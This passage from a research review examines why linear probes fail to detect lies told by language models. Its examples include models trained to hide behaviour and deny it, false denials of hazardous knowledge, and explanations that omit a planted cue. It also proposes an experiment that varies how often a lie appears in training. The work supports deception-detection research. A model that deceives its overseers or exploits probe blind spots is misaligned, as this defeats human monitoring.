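The poor results on small models fit the idea that limited capacity degrades rare features most. But small models are also worse at working out what is true and at following a long conversation, which would make their lies harder to detect for reasons unrelated to frequency. To attribute the poor results to frequency, researchers would have to show that as models shrink, detection worsens more for rare kinds of lie than for common ones.

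Most of the other failures seem to come from a mismatched probe. When a representation is weak, noise hides the signal and the AUROC should be close to 0.5. Moustafa and colleagues' main linear probe scored about 0.13 on false denials of hazardous knowledge, so the activations clearly separated the two groups of answers, but in the opposite direction to the one the probe had learned. That difference may not have been honesty, since a denial of knowledge also resembles a refusal. Even so, a feature that the model had failed to learn would not produce such a low score.

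The results on fine-tuned models are also evidence against a simple frequency account. Cooney and colleagues trained each model on about 2,000 questions, many of them examples of the hidden behaviour or of denying it. If practice made deception easier to detect, probes should have done well on these models, but they did worse than on prompted lies. A frequency account could still explain this if prompted lies reuse features that pretraining on fiction had already made precise, while a short period of fine-tuning adds little. Hollinsworth and colleagues got higher scores on many of the same models, which suggests that the earlier probes were a large part of the reason for the low scores.

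The Olmo checkpoints give little support to the idea that a category's frequency in the training text determines when a model learns it. If it did, the directions for the seven kinds of harm should have developed at different times, but they changed together. Maruyama and colleagues attribute this to changes in the whole network. The result is only weak evidence against the idea, because they did not count how often each category appeared in the training text. The largest single change came between pretraining and the first stage of post-training. This is consistent with post-training altering which distinctions are useful, but other effects of the new training could also explain it.

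Sometimes there may be no representation of deception to find, regardless of training data frequency. Hopkins and colleagues taught models by example that a star marks the correct answer, then placed the star beside a wrong one. The models often chose the starred answer and gave a plausible explanation that did not mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this a lie but point out that the process that writes the explanation may have no information about why the model chose the answer. In that case the model is not hiding anything, and a detector trained on the label has no hidden knowledge to detect.

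None of these studies varied how often a kind of lie appeared in the model's training data. A probe might miss a lie because the lie was rare in that data or because the probe was trained on other kinds of lie, so an experiment would have to vary both. Researchers could train several otherwise identical models on text with 10, 1,000 or 100,000 examples of one kind of lie, such as an assistant hiding a failed backup. For each model, they would train one probe on other kinds of lie and another on many examples of this one, matched with honest answers that have similar wording, topics and instructions. They would test all the probes on the same new responses, and use an untrained network to measure how well the lies can be detected from wording alone.

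| Cause of poor detection | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on matching lies |
|---|---|---|
| The lie is rare in the model's training data | Improves as the model sees more examples | Improves as the model sees more examples |
| The probe's training set does not match | Poor at every count | Good at every count |
| The model lacks the information | Poor at every count | Poor at every count |

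This design tests how models represent lies in their input. To test a model's own deception, researchers would instead vary how many of its deceptive answers they reward in post-training. They would then check independently that the model believes the claims it falsely denies, and compare those false denials with true denials in the same words, a comparison Hollinsworth and colleagues made.
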